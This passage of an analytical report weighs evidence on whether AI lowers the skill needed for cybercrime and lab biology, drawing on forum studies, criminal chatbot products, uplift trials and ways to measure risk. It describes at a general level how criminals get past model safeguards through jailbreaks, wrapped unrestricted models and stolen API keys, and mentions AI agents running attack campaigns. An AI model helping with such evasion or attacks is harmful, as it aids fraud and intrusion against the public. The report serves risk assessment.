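| Hacking | 682 | 1.04% |
| Banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Money laundering | 5 | 0.04% |
| All nine communities | 1,102 | 0.30% |

The low percentages may understate how many people used AI, because a fraudster who has ChatGPT write an email has no need to mention it, and the search would have missed a post that just said "AI". The difference between communities is more informative. Launderers need accounts and people they can trust, which may be why they discussed AI so little. But how much a community discusses AI is a poor guide to how well AI works for it, since hackers on Dread discussed AI the most, while Hughes and colleagues found that it worked best in spam and social fraud.

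### Learning to hack is partly social

Even a perfect AI tutor might not bring many new people into hacking. Hughes and colleagues argue that newcomers join forums for friends and status as well as information, and learn the trade by taking part. Many members disliked the AI-written posts filling their forums. One member wrote that they came for human company, and that anyone who wanted to talk to a chatbot could go elsewhere.

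Long discussions of criminal chatbots seemed to serve the same social purpose. Users posted their conversations with a chatbot to show that it would talk about crime, and speculated about what it might do one day, but hardly anyone reported learning to hack from it.

This argument applies best to people who want to become hackers. Someone who only wants money may not care about belonging, and doesn't need to learn how to hack if an AI agent carries out the attack, so they might never join a forum.

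### Two scenarios

Hughes and colleagues judged how far AI had changed cybercrime by comparing what they saw with two imagined outcomes. In the more disruptive one, which they call the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person could use AI agents to do work now split among many specialised suppliers. People would still do some maintenance, but the industry's structure would change.

In the smaller one, "vibercrime", criminals use AI for coding and basic automation but still commit much the same crimes. Skilled developers work somewhat faster and can look after more projects. Lower barriers also let in beginners, who flood the market with fragile software they don't understand.

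The evidence up to December 2025 was closer to the smaller scenario, though even that had only partly happened. Coding assistants saved time for people who already had skills, but there was little sign of beginners succeeding with them. The closest match to the larger scenario was the contest between bot operators and the platforms trying to detect them, which began years before ChatGPT.

Safeguards may explain part of this. Users had shared plenty of "jailbreaks", ways to get a model to ignore its restrictions, but after late 2024 they complained that new ones were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to models they could run offline, which were slower and much less capable. Beginners on the forums were therefore often using restricted or inferior AI, so their failures are weak evidence about what the best models could do for them.

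The market for fake nude images shows how much safeguards can affect the skill that misuse requires. In 2023 a seller on one forum charged $1 per picture, and Hughes and colleagues take the popularity of such services as a sign that most customers could not easily make the images themselves. In early 2026 xAI loosened Grok's restrictions, which let untrained users produce intimate images of people without their consent.

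### Did the first half of 2026 change the picture?

Coding models improved sharply around the time the original sample ended, so Hughes and colleagues extended it by seven months, to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. If all the extra threads date from those seven months, people were starting threads at about four times the earlier monthly rate. Changes in forum coverage could explain some of the increase.

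The researchers found that cybercriminals had begun using Claude for coding on a large scale in January, as the legitimate software industry did. They mostly used it for ordinary programming to support illegal businesses. Some used agents for dull administrative jobs, and more people discussed racks of mobile phones for running fake accounts. Requests and advertisements for AI skills became common.

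But beginners were still complaining that they couldn't get anything useful out of the tools. This time the researchers read 575 threads closely. The language model had selected 548 of them, so the sample leaned heavily towards vibe coding and is a poor measure of how common AI use had become. It is more useful for judging whether beginners were succeeding, because we would expect them to mention success in threads about coding with AI.

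One new pattern is harder to reconcile with the idea that the skill requirement had not changed. People repeatedly announced that they had finished software with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Others reported falling prices for software services and freelance work becoming scarce. We would expect this if many more people could produce passable code. But we can't tell from the study how skilled the new producers were, and experienced programmers working faster would also push prices down.

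The update therefore changes the study's finding on adoption, which went from patchy to widespread, but not its conclusion about beginners. Hughes and colleagues still see no evidence that AI had majorly disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime by mid-2026. They may be underrating what falling software prices imply, but the unsold projects support their wider argument that coding rarely held these businesses back.

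### The chatbots sold to criminals

A criminal who cannot get help from an ordinary chatbot might buy one advertised as never refusing. The most famous of these, WormGPT, appeared on a hacking forum on 28 June 2023, according to SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026), although *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, by Ciancaglini and Sancho, dates its launch to March. Its creator shut it down in August 2023 after heavy publicity, and other sellers have used the name since.

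Zilong Lin and colleagues studied 212 services in 2023 that sold AI help with tasks such as writing malicious code, phishing emails and fake websites. *Malla* (2024) reports that these services relied on eight underlying AI services. A typical seller put a new interface on a mainstream model or a free, unrestricted one. The researchers got basic attack code from the products they tried, but the models of 2023 are a poor guide to what buyers can get now.

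The arrangement behind the products has changed much less. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a report by the American security company Rapid7, describes several of the better-known products, as do Ciancaglini and Sancho of Trend Micro.

| Product | What the seller offers | What investigators found | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later versions of WormGPT | Unrestricted AI for crime | Often a commercial model behind a new interface, with no link to the original | Varies by seller |
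| FraudGPT | An assistant for every stage of fraud | Now mostly an interface to mainstream models | A few hundred dollars a month at launch |
| Xanthorox | A private model on the seller's own computers | Probably one or more mainstream models, such as Google's | $300 a month |
| KawaiiGPT | A free alternative | Relies on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2 | Free |

On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, buyers complained that the chatbots couldn't produce working code unless an expert guided them. When the apparent makers of one well-known product closed it in 2024, they said it was only an unrestricted chatbot built on a free model, and that anyone could have done as well or better with ChatGPT. Rapid7 calls many of the smaller brands "scam-of-the-month" services, and by 2026 scammers were also selling fake upgrades to Claude.

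Criminal AI brands still attract a lot of attention. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed 163 conversations from 21 forums between January and July 2025. About fifty of these centred on criminal AI products, and WormGPT accounted for 26% of product mentions, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*. Palo Alto Networks' researchers warn that WormGPT and KawaiiGPT lower the skill barrier, according to Digital Watch's *Underground AI tools marketed for hacking raise alarms among cybersecurity experts*. That is plausible for a beginner who wants a phishing email in good English, but it is much less plausible that these products offer anything beyond the models they are built on.

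Many criminals have come to the same view and want cheap access to the mainstream models. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* finds that they concentrate on existing models because using them is cheaper, faster and more reliable than building their own. Sellers offer stolen accounts and access keys that let buyers use a leading model at someone else's expense. Sandle's *AI-as-a-service* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the trade was mainly in prompts, tools and access for familiar kinds of fraud.

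Running a model privately avoids the developer's monitoring but costs far more. Check Point reports that criminals who try it need hardware costing $5,000 to more than $50,000 and get worse results. Even experienced sellers of attack tools called the practice "more of a burden than something productive".

For everyone else, price is hardly an obstacle. Paubox, an email-security company, mentions phishing tools for $8, and Rapid7 found entry-level memberships starting at a few dozen dollars, though professional systems can cost thousands. We can't infer much from these prices about how much skill a product replaces, because useful and useless chatbots both cost little to set up and can both be cheap.

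### Who is still hiring?

Securelist's *Inside the dark web job market* lists developers, penetration testers and money launderers among the most sought-after specialists on underground forums. It reports research by the Russian security company Kaspersky, which examined 2,225 job posts from between January 2023 and June 2025. Developers made up 17% of the advertised roles, according to Khaleej Times' *AI layoffs drive technology workers to dark web jobs*. If AI were replacing criminal expertise, we might expect fewer vacancies for programmers.

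Arabian Business reports average monthly pay of about $2,000 for developers, $4,000 for penetration testers and more than $5,000 for reverse engineers, who work out how a program functions without its source code. A month of a developer's time cost nearly seven times as much as a month of Xanthorox, but criminals were evidently still willing to hire developers.

Applicants wrote 55% of the posts and employers 45%, and 69% of the applicants would take any job. Kaspersky attributes the surplus of applicants to layoffs and an influx of younger people. The median age of all applicants was 24. Many of them probably had few skills, and AI makes unskilled labor less valuable to an employer.

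The two main counts of job posts show different trends. Al Bawaba's *Dark web attracts laid-off workers, teenagers, and elite talent* (2025), a Kaspersky press release, reports that the number of posts doubled between early 2023 and early 2024 and was no higher a year later. But SecurityBrief Asia's *Dark web job posts for AI & social engineering skills surge* (2025) reports ReliaQuest's finding that by mid-2025, the year's posts had already matched the total for 2024. ReliaQuest included forums such as Exploit and RAMP, which vet their members, and also counted people advertising themselves. Demand may have kept growing among experienced criminals after it levelled off elsewhere.

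Both counts end in mid-2025, just as coding agents were coming into wide use, and the evidence for 2026 is less systematic. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports more offers since January to hire or team up with people who can use AI for crime. Recruiters who used to advertise for coders and con artists were now looking for "prompt engineers". This demand suggests that using AI for crime still takes skill, but the recruiters may just be following a fashion, and Sophos didn't say how many jobs were filled or what they paid.

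Some malware writers still feared for their income. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, describes one who complained that AI would take money from people who write malware by hand and that the products would get worse. This complaint and the falling prices that Hughes and colleagues noticed suggest that routine coding was losing value while people who could get good results from AI were becoming more valuable.

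### Why do AI developers see something different?

Anthropic's records look much more alarming than the forums do. They include the ransomware seller who apparently couldn't have written the program alone, and the company takes the 832 accounts it banned as evidence that users are moving on to live attacks without becoming more skilled.

Both accounts could be accurate, because Anthropic looks for the worst misuse of its own models, while Hughes and colleagues wanted to know what forum members typically do. If 10,000 beginners tried to build an attack tool with AI and 1% succeeded, 9,900 could truthfully tell a forum that it hadn't worked for them, and the 100 successes would still give a company enough cases for years of threat reports.

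Forum members ask whether AI is better than a free script, while Anthropic's investigators ask whether the user could have done the same work without AI.

Timing explains only some of the gap. Most of the forum sample predates the jump in model performance in early 2026, and members may need months to learn a new tool and write guides to it. But Anthropic reported the ransomware seller in August 2025, when Hughes and colleagues were still finding no successful beginners. Their update also covers the months after RAND's agent solved its practice attacks. Beginners on the forums were either not using such agents or not talking about their success.

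If one discussion in 1,000 had described a beginner's success, the researcher who read more than 20,000 would have seen about twenty. The lack of such accounts means that either successes were very rare or the people who had them kept quiet. Check Point believes that skilled users leave far fewer traces on open forums, and VoidLink's developer was discovered only through a mistake.

Hughes and colleagues accept that people may keep quiet about a method that works, but they argue that it would still soon have produced guides, tools and services for sale. This is a good argument because forum members like to show off and sell things. Yet the researchers read a decline in talk about AI-written articles as a sign that the method had matured and no longer needed discussing. Silence about AI hacking could in principle mean the same thing, but AI hacking never had the burst of discussion that the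 articles had first, when people shared strategies and reported success.

AI could also remove the reason to visit forums. Beginners used to go there to ask questions, which could draw insults, and to buy what they couldn't make. An AI agent can now answer their questions and make those things for them. Forum members were already complaining of falling traffic and an ageing membership, which some blamed on Google's AI summaries. The people who stay may be the ones who most value company and traditional skill, which would make the forums look more sceptical of AI as others leave. Some communities have probably also moved to Telegram or Discord.

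Everyone who reports on this subject has something to gain. Dupont and colleagues accuse the security industry of using fear to sell products. They cite an MIT Sloan report that claimed 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled, a claim security professionals quickly debunked. But Dupont's team got its own data from a company that sells threat intelligence. AI developers want to show that they catch criminals, and publicizing a dramatic case also advertises what their model can do, though it may invite regulation. Academics get attention for showing that claims are exaggerated. The University of Edinburgh's headline, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, is starker than the revised study, which describes widespread adoption in 2026.

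More recent reports suggest that criminal forums are starting to take up AI agents. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Bitsight described a 67% rise in talk of AI agents and an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums, powered by stolen access to AI models. In November, *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) covered a study that found criminals using agents to carry out whole attack campaigns. This is the kind of market that Hughes and colleagues expected to see if agents gave criminals a real advantage. But a tool being for sale doesn't show that it gives them one, because earlier criminal chatbots found plenty of customers without being much use.

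## Does AI help novices with work done by hand?

A cybercriminal's tools are all software, so AI can in principle operate them. But in laboratory biology, somebody usually has to do the experiment by hand, which takes practice to do well. Researchers have also run large controlled trials in this field, because they worry that AI could help an untrained person produce a dangerous virus.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

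*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 novices had the use of a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were not a cross-section of the public. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

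Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus. They got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which of the available materials they needed. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
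| Finished the cell-culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Finished the cell-culture task, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

So few people finished the core tasks that two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes with some confidence that AI had no large effect on finishing all three tasks, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

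The gain in cell culture is better evidence that AI helps, but it is borderline. It just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance among all participants (*p* = 0.059) and met it among regular attenders (*p* = 0.025), a comparison that leaves out 25 people. Both figures come from one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. The result is surprising because cell culture depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor.

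After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 22 separate tests would provide, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. A model that allows for this gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

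Between the second week and the eighth, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

### Four times as accurate at a computer

AI made a much larger difference when novices only had to answer questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of computer-based problems. Ten people from fields such as philosophy and English alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one long task each, with or without AI. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63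 to 6.87).

If that is a ratio of average scores, the internet group must have averaged below about 24%, since nobody can score more than 100%. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert score. However, the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

Better models don't explain the gap between the two trials, because both used models from much the same period. Chance probably doesn't explain it either, since the interval from the laboratory ends at 2.62 and the interval from the computer tasks begins at 2.63. The two figures are far apart, though we shouldn't read much into the exact numbers because they measure different things.

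One reason for the gap is that a model can answer a written question without help. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices apparently didn't get everything they could have from the models. In the laboratory, the novice still had to do the physical work because the model couldn't do it.

A test gives credit for every right answer, but a single uncorrected mistake can ruin a laboratory procedure or a hacking attack with many steps.

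A novice must notice a mistake before fixing it. A chatbot can only use what the user types or photographs, and a novice may not realise that their technique is poor or that something looks wrong. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But neither the number of images uploaded nor the amount of AI use predicted success in cell culture.

### Was the problem in their hands?

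Many of the novices seem to have had the wrong plan, so a lack of manual skill may not fully explain why they failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, examined the AI group's chat logs and notebooks for one of the core tasks. The task began with a planning stage that people could do entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people who started the task, only 29 were using a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

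More than half of the 60 people therefore went wrong before practical skill could decide the outcome, often after bad advice from a model. If everyone had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who had one, about 25 would have finished, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan may also have been more careful workers. And 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so the practical work would have remained a substantial barrier even with better advice.

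In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without. They estimate that learning to recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose unfamiliar ones takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, takes the opposing view that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship.

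The trial is better evidence that people can learn individual techniques quickly than that they can soon put a whole project together. More than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture without a teacher, which fits SecureBio's estimate. But only 9 of the 153 participants finished all three core tasks in eight weeks. Participants also had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real novice would have to obtain first, and the trial kept the tasks separate and simplified some of them.

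### The UK institute's findings

Results from the UK AI Security Institute's own studies look more favourable to AI at first. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set of laboratory instructions, compared with people using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 54% success rate with AI, which is 2.7 times as high.

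Even so, the effect is large, and it agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result because writing instructions is also desk work. The institute had people carry out selected AI-written instructions in a laboratory, and the instructions proved workable. This shows that AI-written instructions can be good enough, but not that the novices who obtained them could have followed them.

The institute reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who used it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and no comparison with people who lacked AI. Five people in the other trial finished the core tasks with only the internet, so success with AI is not by itself evidence that AI helped. Heavier use may not have caused the higher success either, because persistent people probably ask more questions and make more attempts.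 Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success in cell culture. The institute's laboratory findings are compatible with a modest benefit like the one in the pooled estimate, but they are not enough to estimate its size.

### What about models from 2026?

The laboratory trial tested models that are now more than a year old. A co-author, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), says four new leading models appeared during the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that derailed participants, and cope better with badly worded questions. They think a new trial might find more uplift, which is plausible at least for the planning stage.

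Nobody appears to have published such a trial yet. In an Amazon-led study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote plans for four kinds of weapon attack and specialists rated them. In most categories, a non-expert was someone who had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the field. The study confirmed a material improvement from AI only for radiological weapons. No one carried out any part of the plans.

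The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Beam's developer, Reflection, describes a small test of whether Beam helped novices plan a biological task more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. The novices who used Beam scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reflection said in November that its laboratory trials were at an early stage.

Tests of the models themselves suggest that they still need help with laboratory judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria were based on the laboratory's actual decisions, so a sensible alternative could lose points. The agents' responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, but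 a novice wouldn't know which hint to give.

People with some training might therefore gain more than complete beginners. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that basic university-level biology helps users ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed AI's effect, but they could test this only on cell culture, and nearly all their participants were inexperienced.

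A large uplift in a future trial would not imply an equal rise in harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They had overestimated how much AI would help in 2025, so this forecast deserves some caution.

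### Ways around the physical barrier

A robot could do the manual work for a novice. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote a procedure and successfully ran it on a laboratory robot. This is good evidence that software can carry out physical work as well as describe it, but it covers only one procedure, on equipment that somebody else provided. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes automated laboratories that run around the clock but still need trained people to fix problems. For now, a person with access to such a laboratory is unlikely to be a novice working alone.

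Paying a contract laboratory would avoid the need for practical skill, much as paying a "booter" service lets a customer attack a website without learning how. The trials provide no evidence on how well this would work, and Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't get outside help. Staff at a legitimate laboratory, unlike the operators of a criminal service, may recognise a dangerous request and refuse it.

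Instructional videos are already lowering the barrier to some extent. In *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, Revill and Jefferson (2014) argued long before chatbots that information and communications technology had reduced parts of the tacit knowledge barrier. YouTube was popular in the trial, which fits their argument. Both groups could watch it, so the trial measured what AI adds to video. It may have found little benefit from AI partly because the videos had already taught people what to do with their hands.

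An AI that watched a novice work could help more by correcting mistakes the novice had missed. In mid-2025, models first beat experts in the UK institute's tests at answering questions about photographs of laboratory problems. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* cautions that benchmarks built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. The institute's questions are more relevant because they came from problems a novice would face, but a model that answers them well may not improve a novice's results at the bench. Professional scientists seem to face a similar limit so far. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

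### Why hacking lacks this barrier

An AI agent that breaks into a computer can do all the work a novice would otherwise do by hand. It types commands, reads error messages and tries again, as RAND's agent did on challenges that most people using chatbots had failed. In the biology trials, the novice had to carry out the advice, but in hacking, an operator who hinders the model can leave the work to it.

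Practice is also faster in software. A novice whose experiments each take a week to fail gets eight attempts in eight weeks, while an agent whose commands each take a minute to fail gets 480 in an eight-hour day and doesn't need to have learned anything beforehand. Against a defended network, some of those attempts would set off an alarm, but a lack of manual skill would not hold the agent back.

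We therefore can't infer much about novice hackers from the modest uplift in the laboratory, or about biological weapons from the success of hacking agents. Laboratory work is more like the few steps in digital crime that still require someone to be physically present, such as a money mule opening a bank account in person or a romance scammer meeting a victim who insists on it. AI can explain how to do these things, but a person has to do them.

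## How can the remaining skill requirement be measured?

Studies of novices have reported results as ratios, percentage points, steps completed and dollars. Only some of these figures are about skill, and none is enough by itself.

### Candidate measures

Suppose researchers ask people at three skill levels to carry out the same practice attack. Half of each group gets AI and half gets only the internet.

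| Participants | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20% | 50% |
| Experienced computer users | 35% | 65% |
| IT professionals | 55% | 80% |

If *p*₁ is the success rate with AI and *p*₀ the rate without it, we can express uplift as a difference or as a ratio:

difference = *p*₁ − *p*₀

ratio = *p*₁ / *p*₀

For the novices, the difference is 30 percentage points and the ratio is 2.5. The difference is easier to interpret, because it means 30 more people succeed out of every 100 who try. But both figures describe a change, so neither measures how much skill the task still takes. A rise from 1% to 31% is also 30 points, yet most novices would still fail.

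Some developers use "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no human participants.

A more direct measure of the skill requirement is the lowest skill level at which people reach a chosen success rate. At 50%, the imaginary attack requires an IT professional without AI but only a novice with it. At 80%, nobody succeeds often enough without AI, but IT professionals do with it. The right success rate to choose depends on the crime. The criminals who used Cairn could accept a 10% success rate, but someone with only one chance to attack a particular bank would want much better odds.

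This measure also depends on where researchers draw the lines between levels. Gupta and colleagues required a non-expert to have taken at least one course, except for nuclear weapons, where they required no training. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, asks researchers who recruit "novices" to state how they defined the term.

For agents, researchers can count how often a person has to step in during a completed operation. This count can mislead because restarting a frozen program and telling the agent to try a different strategy each count as one intervention, although only the second takes expertise. Researchers would learn more by recording what each intervention involved and checking whether a novice could have done the same. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest an easier method, inferring the knowledge a user still needs from features such as the complexity of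 the prompts. But a novice can copy an expert's long prompt, and a short prompt may contain the key idea.

Human time and money per success are easier to record:

time per success = time per attempt / success rate

The labour needed for each successful attack is the average labour per attempt divided by the success rate, because failed attempts take time too. In a ransomware example, Murray and colleagues assume that half of a gang's attempts fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is 4.25 days of one person's work. With their estimated success rate of 6.4%, each successful attack takes about 66 days of work. If AI raised the success rate to 8.2%, that would fall to 52 days, even if each attempt took as long as before. This measures labour rather than skill, since an expert's day and a beginner's day count the same.

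The price of hiring someone gives a rough value for their skill. Murray and colleagues mention $1,500 a year to rent the Blackhole exploit kit, perhaps $10,000 to $50,000 for a ready-made exploit for a particular weakness, and about 20% of the ransom for the ransomware's supplier. If AI made these skills common, we would expect prices to fall. However, prices also fall when demand drops, and they include payment for the risk of arrest. Advertised prices may also come from scammers, and this method can't measure the skill needed for tasks that nobody sells.

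### How large does a trial have to be?

Suppose a trial has 40 people in each group and roughly half of them succeed. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.112

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 22 percentage points. If the AI group does 18 points better, as the novices did on the easiest chain in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, the interval runs from −4 to 40 points. That result isn't statistically significant, but it doesn't show that AI is no help, because it is compatible with a gain twice as large as the one observed.

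Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect that exists. If the true gain is 18 points, a trial of this size gets a significant result only a little more than a third of the time. To detect the gain 80% of the time, a trial would need about 120 people in each group.

Testing whether AI helps novices more than experts takes even more people. With 40 people in each of four groups (novices and experts, with and without AI), the margin of error on the difference between the two gains is 31 percentage points. A trial of that size could easily fail to detect that novices gain much more than experts.

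A small trial that finds a significant effect tends to overestimate its size. In our example, an observed gain has to reach about 22 points to be significant, so every significant gain overstates the true gain of 18 points. *Principles and Guidelines* cites evidence that repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the original ones.

The same guidelines recommend a stricter standard for new claims about AI's effects, *p* < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. A trial would then need about 205 people per group to detect an 18-point gain. The stricter standard reduces false alarms, but it also makes a small trial more likely to miss a real danger. The guidelines also ask researchers to publish the effect size and its confidence interval, so readers can see how large a gain the trial can't rule out.

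*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that these studies should describe how different people work with AI, so the usual rules about statistical power matter less, although a larger study will still capture more. Description can explain results that a success rate cannot. For example, SecureBio and RAND read chat logs and found that many novices in the biology trial had started from an unworkable plan. But finding out whether the skill requirement has fallen requires a comparison large enough to detect the change.

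### When almost nobody succeeds

A large trial can still be uninformative if its tasks are too hard, a problem called a floor effect. Fewer than 7% of either group finished the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues, and Sperisen and colleagues note that almost nobody in RAND's human trial completed the harder challenges. AI might have taken many of those participants from having little skill to being nearly competent while barely changing the number who finished.

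Tasks that are too easy cause a ceiling effect. If 95% of people succeed with only the internet, AI can raise the success rate by at most five percentage points.

Ratios are especially unreliable when success rates are close to zero. Suppose one person in 40 succeeds without AI and four in 40 succeed with it. The ratio is 4, but the difference is only 7.5 percentage points. If one more person had succeeded without AI, the ratio would have been 2, and if nobody had, it would have been infinite. Even if AI made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time.

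A ratio also leaves out how common success is. A rise from 0.1% to 0.4% and a rise from 20% to 80% are both fourfold, but only the second means that most people can now do the task. A ratio such as the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found is therefore much more informative alongside the two success rates.

The best way to avoid a test that nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone completes is to include tasks of graded difficulty, so that at least some fall between those extremes. Researchers can also count the steps each person completes, which detects smaller improvements but doesn't replace a count of finished attacks.

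### Which steps cost attackers the most?

None of these measures shows how much harm a lower skill requirement would do. Researchers can connect tests with harm by finding the steps that require the most resources from attackers and testing AI on those. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their framework on this idea. They examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical attack chains: phishing, malware, denial of service (overloading a website), intercepting communications, zero-day attacks and two common attacks on web applications.

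To estimate costs, the researchers recruited ten of Google's offensive security experts and had each study two real attacks from a list of 13, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the 2017 Equifax breach. For each phase of an attack, the experts estimated how many days and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI. The experts then reviewed one another's estimates. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

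Preparing the malicious code or other tools was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Studying the target was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. If AI did all the preparation for free in an attack with average costs, the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If AI also did all the studying of the target for free, the budget would pay for 2.2 times as many.

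These averages depend heavily on which attacks are included. The attackers' final actions inside the victim's systems took 18% on average, but only 11% without the SolarWinds espionage campaign. The researchers also chose the 13 attacks for their exceptional impact, so the costs of an ordinary fraud could be quite different.

The framework also measures labour better than skill. Suppose an attack takes 100 days of work, and one of those days requires a technique that only a few hundred people have mastered. That day is 1% of the total, so it doesn't count as a bottleneck, yet it keeps every novice out. An AI that could do only that day's work would save an expert team just one day, but it might let thousands of new people attempt the attack.

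Rodriguez and colleagues propose repeating their tests as models improve, with a "basket of cyber goods" modelled on the basket economists use to measure inflation. A fall in the basket's price would be an early warning that attacks are getting cheaper. Their published test used hacking challenges relevant to the bottlenecks, so converting a solve rate into dollars saved still requires judgement.

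### From a benchmark score to a dollar loss

Murray and colleagues try to estimate damage from a test score, using the four factors described earlier (attackers, attempts, success rate and loss). Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method. The researchers first estimate each factor for a world where AI gives attackers no real help. They then ask experts how each factor would change if an AI could solve all the problems in a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) up to a certain difficulty. Finally, they combine the answers in a simulation that draws thousands of possible values for every factor.

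The most detailed example is a ransomware attack on a company with 75 to 250 employees. Without AI, the most likely estimates are 10 gangs of this type, 200 attempts per gang each year, a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million in damage per success. Multiplying these gives about $102 million in damage a year.

The 6.4% is a product of nine steps that can fail. One is initial access, in which the gang breaks in through a weakness in a program the company has exposed to the internet. The benchmark for this step is BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities.

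| AI available to the gang | Chance of initial access | Number of gangs |
|---|---|---|
| No useful AI | 60% | 10 |
| Best AI of October 2025, which solved 12.5% of BountyBench | 66% | 12 |
| AI that solves the hardest problems in BountyBench | 77% | 18 |

If only initial access changed, the AI of 2025 would raise the overall success rate from 6.4% to 7.1% and yearly losses to about $113 million. The strongest AI would raise them to 8.2% and about $131 million. The increases are modest partly because this step begins after the gang has found a company with a vulnerable program, so they exclude any help AI gives in finding such companies.

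If the number of gangs rose to 18 and nothing else changed, losses would grow by about 77%, compared with 28% from better initial access. A lower skill requirement mainly adds attackers, so evidence of how many there are matters a great deal.

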